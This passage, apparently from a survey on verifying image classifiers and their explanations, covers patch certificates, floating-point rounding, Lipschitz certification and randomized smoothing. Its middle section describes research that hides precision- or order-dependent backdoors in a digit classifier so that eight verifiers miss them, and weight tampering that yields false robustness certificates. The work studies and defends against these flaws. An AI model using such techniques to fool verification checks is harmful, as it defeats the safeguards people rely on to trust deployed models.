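| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

The percentages are the average share of altered patches that the explanation is guaranteed to report. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, so these certificates are for full-sized photographs, and each takes less than half a second. However, the certificate doesn't show which patches the classifier needs in an unaltered photograph. The scores also don't show how an ordinary network would treat the whole picture, because each vote comes from about 13 patches.

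### Proofs about idealised networks

As Albarghouthi warned, a proof about exact real numbers may fail in a computer's rounded arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The 64-bit format gives the correct answer. The order of the terms also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in either format.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such sums to hide backdoors in a digit classifier. A hidden unit computes the sum, and its output switches the network between normal and malicious behaviour. One version labelled 98.11% of test digits correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other. They ran eight well-known verifiers, including β-CROWN, on these networks. All eight missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order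 of addition. Szász and colleagues attribute the failures to precision and order rather than to the size of the rounding errors as such. They argue that bounds would be sound if the verifier followed exactly the same order, precision and rounding rules as the computer that runs the network. That is hard when a graphics processor adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

An attacker built those networks on purpose. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests how much rounding matters for ordinary ones. Its certificates rely on Lipschitz continuity, as DeepGame does. The answer is safe if the winning class's lead exceeds a constant L times ε. Checking this takes milliseconds, and the newest versions work on networks with billions of parameters, but the method gives one limit for the whole picture, so it can't distinguish the object from the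 background.

For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. At the usual limits, a search found no altered picture that broke a certificate. Murray then tampered with the weights, adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtracting it in the output. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large numbers magnified the rounding errors. Of the 9,549 test digits that still had certificates, at least 24 had false ones. For CIFAR-10, the figure was 370, or 7.9%.

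To correct for rounding error, Murray calculates how far it could move the scores and requires that much extra margin. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate for which Murray had found a counterexample, and it rejected few valid ones except on CIFAR-10.

Certificates for individual pixels may be more vulnerable to this problem than Murray's. A uniform certificate at a fixed ε often has margin to spare. But VeriX frees pixels until it can free no more, and Liu and colleagues enlarge their boxes until almost no margin is left, so a rounding error that would be harmless elsewhere might matter. Neither Murray nor Szász and colleagues tested explanations of this kind, but adding a rounding allowance to each test would be a sensible precaution.

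The activation function can also cause problems. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign sometimes decreases as its input grows, which never happens in exact arithmetic. Interval bounds computed by applying SoftSign only to the two ends of an input range could therefore miss some outputs.

### What would count as reaching current classifiers

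A convincing result would apply to a network that people use for its accuracy and that nobody trained to be easy to verify. It would cover full-sized photographs, allow changes of at least one brightness step, and hold for the arithmetic on the computer that runs the network. It would also have to prove something about the label and leave few enough pixels undecided for a comparison with human maps to be meaningful.

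The number of pixels may not be the main obstacle. Dividing a photograph into patches of 14 × 14 pixels leaves 256 units to test, fewer than the 784 pixels of a digit image. Patches this small can separate the blade of a shovel from the soil around it, which is about as much detail as the comparison with people needs. The harder part is proving anything about a large network when a whole patch may vary.

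Randomized smoothing might help here. The formula of Cohen and colleagues still holds if noise is added only to the background and the object's pixels stay fixed. This would certify that no background change within radius R alters the smoothed classifier's answer, and it would require only repeated runs of the network. Researchers could compute such a certificate for the models in the ClickMe comparison, using human-drawn outlines of the objects.

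The main weakness would be that the certificate covers only small changes. If the background fills half the photograph, a radius of 1 is only enough to change every colour value in it by about one brightness step. Replacing soil with a kitchen floor takes a far larger change, so tests that swap the whole background would still be necessary.
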